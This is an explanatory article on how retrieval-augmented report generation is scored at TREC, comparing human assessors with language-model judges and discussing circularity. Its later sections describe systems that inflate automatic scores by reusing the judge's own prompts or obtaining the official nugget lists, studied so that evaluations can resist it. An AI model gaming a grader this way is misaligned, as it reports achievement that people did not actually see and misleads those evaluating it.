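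The first results from the 2026 RAG track include a much larger gap between assessors and automatic evaluation. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports official scores for one run from a team at Yale. On 25 requests, assessors found that the run's answers covered 46.1 percent of the vital nuggets, while the automatic evaluation found 7.7 percent. For all nuggets, the figures were 48.1 and 6.2 percent.

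Irankhah and colleagues link the gap to their system's trouble in writing coherent, complete answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because a bad answer should do badly on both scores. The automatic evaluation must have used different facts, matched them much more strictly, or both. A single run can't show whether the ranking of systems changed, but a developer who saw only the automatic score would have thought the system had almost completely failed.

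After three years of the same track, no fixed correction would convert automatic scores to human scores, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model, the prompt and the answers.

The choice of judge matters outside nugget scoring too. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* describes a test, run before submission to the 2026 track, in which language models compared the system's answers with a baseline from the organisers on 20 requests. The system won 17.5 percent of the comparisons with one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the judge, 25 percent with another and 45 percent with a third. The order in which the judge saw the two answers also affected the result, and the judges' preferences correlated with answer length. Nugget matches should be easier to judge consistently than these overall preferences, because each match involves a narrower question.

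The RMIT team's official results also show that human preferences can vary between assessments. When assessors compared whole answers freely, they significantly preferred a run built on the open-weight model GLM-5, although it had lower automated coverage than some of the team's other runs. In a second batch, where assessors had nuggets to guide them, they preferred a run built on a GPT-5.6 model.

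### Auto-ARGUE against people in RAGTIME

In RAGTIME 2025, people wrote the nuggets, and Auto-ARGUE, running on Meta's Llama 3 70B, had only to match them and check the citations. Lawrie and colleagues compared its results with the human judgments of the short reports. Even on this relatively easy task, Kendall's tau for nugget coverage was 0.549, so the two rankings ordered more than one in five pairs of runs differently. Tau was 0.663 for sentence support and 0.622 for F1.

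The scores were also far apart. The table shows six of the runs.

| Run | Coverage, Auto-ARGUE | Coverage, people | Support, Auto-ARGUE | Support, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extractive_rag | 0.498 | 0.227 | 0.771 | 0.550 |
| las_ag_round_robin | 0.426 | 0.232 | 0.732 | 0.312 |
| hltime-gpt5.searcher | 0.500 | 0.176 | 0.660 | 0.338 |
| cru-ablR-PlaidX | 0.347 | 0.178 | 0.934 | 0.643 |
| genaius-question | 0.478 | 0.124 | 0.653 | 0.265 |
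| v1_qwen | 0.223 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.038 |

Auto-ARGUE changed the ranking of runs because it raised some scores more than others. It roughly doubled the coverage of extractive_rag and nearly quadrupled that of genaius-question, which ranked in the bottom quarter of the multilingual runs on the human measure but near the top on Auto-ARGUE's.

RAGTIME's citation rule probably explains a good part of this, since a sentence gets no credit for its nugget if even one of its citations is weak. Auto-ARGUE can't have applied the same rule, because it credited v1_qwen with 22 percent of the nuggets while finding almost none of the run's sentences supported. Human assessors credited the same run with 0.5 percent.

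The correlations also fit this explanation. Human coverage agreed better with Auto-ARGUE's F1 (tau 0.704) than with its coverage (0.549). Like human coverage, F1 takes citation quality into account, so the two coverage scores were not really measuring the same thing. The RAG track avoids this problem because its nugget score ignores citations, which makes agreement easier to reach.

Another possible cause is the model. Llama 3 70B is smaller and older than GPT-4.1, and Auto-ARGUE also has to make more kinds of decision than AutoNuggetizer does. No published test has run the two programs with the same model on the same reports, so it's hard to say how much the model matters. Auto-ARGUE's results have also varied between tests. An earlier test on the NeuCLIR reports found a tau of 0.73 with the human ranking. Li and colleagues repeated it and got 0.63, and they attributed the drop to randomness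 in the model and stricter prompts in a newer version.

The runs also had similar scores. Human assessors gave 42 of the 47 multilingual runs a coverage between 0.10 and 0.23, and some teams submitted up to ten variants of one system, whereas the 2024 RAG test included at most two runs per team and task. Small judging errors can easily reorder such runs, but some of the disagreements involve runs with clearly different scores. Agreement fell from 0.549 to 0.417 under the variant of tau that penalises swaps less when scores are close, whereas it should have risen if near-ties were the main problem.

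The human scores are also an imperfect reference, because a model supplied almost a third of their citation judgments. If anything, this should have made the human and model scores more alike.

The automatic judge for the DRAGUN track, which matches reports to rubrics written by assessors, did better. Zhang and colleagues report a tau of 0.872 between its ranking and the human ranking for reports, and 0.678 for the task in which systems propose questions about a news article. The rubric answers are short and specific, so matching them to a 250-word report may be easier than matching nuggets and citations sentence by sentence. Agreement may have been lower on the question task because deciding whether two questions are similar is a vaguer judgment.

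### DoGMaTiQ, a generator of question nuggets

AutoNuggetizer writes statements, so it can't supply the questions and answers that ARGUE needs. Li and colleagues built DoGMaTiQ to generate them. It first retrieves documents for the request. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then summarises each document in the document's original language, because questions written directly from a document tended to focus on minor details. From each summary, it writes one to six questions with answers in English, putting the answer before the question to reduce invented content.

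The next stage merges duplicate questions. Comparing every pair among 1,000 questions would take almost half a million model calls, so a small model first picks out pairs with similar wording, and Llama 3.3 checks only those. Llama also chooses the best wording for each group of paraphrases, removes implausible answers and decides whether a report must give one answer or all of them.

DoGMaTiQ then uses a classifier to rank the remaining questions by 19 criteria, such as clarity, relevance and fit with the reader's background, and keeps the top 20. Li and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish assessors' nuggets from generated ones that did not paraphrase them.

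DoGMaTiQ was tested on 16 RAGTIME requests and 59 runs, using Auto-ARGUE for all the matching. The first column compares each automatic list with the assessors' lists. The second compares the resulting ranking of runs with the fully human one.

| Source of the nuggets | Tau with assessors' nuggets, matched by Auto-ARGUE | Tau with fully human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | – | 0.578 |
| DoGMaTiQ with Claude | 0.734 | 0.505 |
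| GINGER's method | 0.640 | 0.421 |
| 20 random questions from DoGMaTiQ's candidates | 0.591 | 0.372 |
| DoGMaTiQ with Llama | 0.319 | 0.505 |

The final selection clearly helps, since choosing at random from the same questions did much worse. Choosing the questions that came up in the most documents did even worse on the first comparison, with a tau of 0.541, which suggests that a fact's frequency is not a good guide to its importance.

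Replacing the assessors' nuggets with DoGMaTiQ's lowers agreement with the human ranking only from 0.578 to 0.505. In RAGTIME, most of the disagreement was present even with human nuggets, so work to improve automatic scores for cited reports should probably start with matching and citation checks. In the 2024 RAG test, by contrast, replacing automatic nuggets with human ones considerably improved agreement on individual requests.

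DoGMaTiQ does not reproduce the assessors' lists of questions. For a request about the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues paired ten assessor questions with the closest automatic ones, and only two pairs clearly asked the same thing. In one of the other pairs, the assessor's question was what advances the discovery of water molecules in the meteorite might lead to, while the automatic question was which university's researchers had found asymmetric molecules. Rankings of systems can still agree because a report that covers a subject well tends to answer many reasonable questions about it, and the automatic list is roughly a sample of those questions. This works for ranking systems, but a single report can easily score too high or too low depending on which questions are in the sample.

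RAGTIME's organisers planned to test nugget writing directly in 2026. In the new task, systems receive a request and return a fixed number of one-sentence questions that a report should answer. Assessors then match these questions to their own nuggets, and a system's score is based on how many nuggets its questions match. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### Circularity

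When the same language model writes the nuggets and the reports and then marks the reports, a high score may show only that the model is consistent with itself. Dietz compares this to a fifth-grader grading their own essays. Even a very good model that always rates a certain kind of fact as important would put such facts in both the nugget list and its reports, and nobody would notice that readers wanted something else.

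Some report-writing systems now work the same way as the evaluations. Dietz and colleagues' Crucible first writes its own nuggets. It retrieves documents, has Llama 3.3 turn them into questions and answers, merges duplicates and keeps the best 20, using a ranking much like DoGMaTiQ's. It then searches the documents for passages that answer each question, condenses each useful passage into one sentence, and puts the best sentence for each nugget into the report with a citation to its source. An optional step checks the sentences with Auto-ARGUE's own prompts.

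On the NeuCLIR requests, Auto-ARGUE gave the basic version a nugget recall of 0.584, compared with 0.508 for BulletPoints, the best system in the 2024 pilot, and 0.230 for GINGER. The optional check raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932. Dietz and colleagues warn that the higher figure may result from circularity, because the same prompts and model filtered the sentences and graded them.

*Insider Knowledge* measured how much a system could gain from having the assessors' nuggets. Giving them to Crucible in place of its own nuggets raised recall by 44 to 59 percent. Combining them with Auto-ARGUE's prompts raised every measure to between 0.97 and 0.99. The Crucible team, which ran the experiment, does not regard these scores as genuine achievements.

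A system should not have access to the official list of questions, but it can guess part of it. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible's questions and the assessors' list both included one about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson. Another Crucible question, about the number of cases Bayer had lost, led to a sentence that also answered the assessors' question about what the lawsuits alleged. Guessing should be easier when a model drafts the official list, as in the RAG track, because the system may use the same model.

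Li and colleagues found signs of this in RAGTIME, where Crucible with Llama produced ten of the runs. When Llama also wrote the evaluation's nuggets, these runs formed a separate cluster with inflated scores, which helps explain the tau of 0.319 in the table above. The cluster disappeared when Claude wrote the nuggets. They think Crucible with Claude would probably have produced a similar cluster under Claude's nuggets.

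Circularity can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz tested the relevance grader UMBRELA on systems that used its grades to reorder their results. According to *Insider Knowledge*, tau with the human ranking dropped from 0.89 to 0.63 over 60 systems, and to 0.38 among the top ten. A judge that performed well on last year's systems may therefore fail on next year's, once developers build its methods into them.

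### Replies to the objection

The first reply is that writing from nuggets may just be a good way to write a report. A person preparing a report also asks what the reader needs to know and looks for sources that answer each question. RAGTIME's human judgments partly support this. The assessors gave one Crucible run, cru-ablR-PlaidX, the highest sentence support of any run, 0.643, and it ranked third among the multilingual runs on F1. Auto-ARGUE scored its sentence support at 0.934, so the improvement was real but smaller than the automatic score suggested.

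The evidence on citation filtering is similar. In RAGTIME, filtering raised support from 0.83 to 0.99 under Auto-ARGUE, which scored all the filtered variants between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, human judges scored the team's runs between 0.59 and 0.80. The human judges still distinguished between methods that the automatic judge scored almost the same.

Li and colleagues reply that organisers can protect an evaluation by taking its nuggets from documents and judging with a different family of models from the one the systems use. That worked for the Crucible runs in RAGTIME. The protection is fragile in a public evaluation, though, because the organisers don't control which models participants use, and models from different companies may still have similar tendencies.

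Dietz prefers that people decide what matters and the model only finds it. In the prototype tool, the model suggests wording only after an expert has picked out a fact, and experts can list undesirable content that should lower a report's score. Dietz objects to the common alternative, in which a model proposes facts and a person corrects them, because people under time pressure tend to accept what the machine suggests. Pradeep and colleagues argue that their assessors were not merely approving the lists, because they spent an hour on each. But an assessor can edit carefully and still be influenced by the model's suggestions, and the lower agreement with handwritten lists is consistent with that.

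Having people write the nuggets removes one source of circularity but leaves others. People wrote all the official nuggets used in *Insider Knowledge*, yet Crucible reached near-perfect scores once it had the list. A system can also learn what a particular matching prompt accepts, whoever wrote the nuggets. Human authorship therefore has to be combined with secrecy, at least until the systems have submitted their reports.

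This conflicts with reusing nugget lists, because researchers need access to a list to reuse it. The Crucible team recommends blind testing, in which developers submit software to a platform that runs it on hidden data and returns the scores. TREC's 2026 Auto-Judge track uses such a platform, TIRA, and includes the team's deliberately tuned reports so that judges have to cope with systems that exploit them.

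GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did most of the judging and nugget writing in these tests, all date from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger. A newer model would probably make fewer matching mistakes, such as overlooking a paraphrase or a fact spread over two sentences. It would still need to be given the facts a particular reader wanted. If the newest models also write the reports, the same model may again be both writer and judge.
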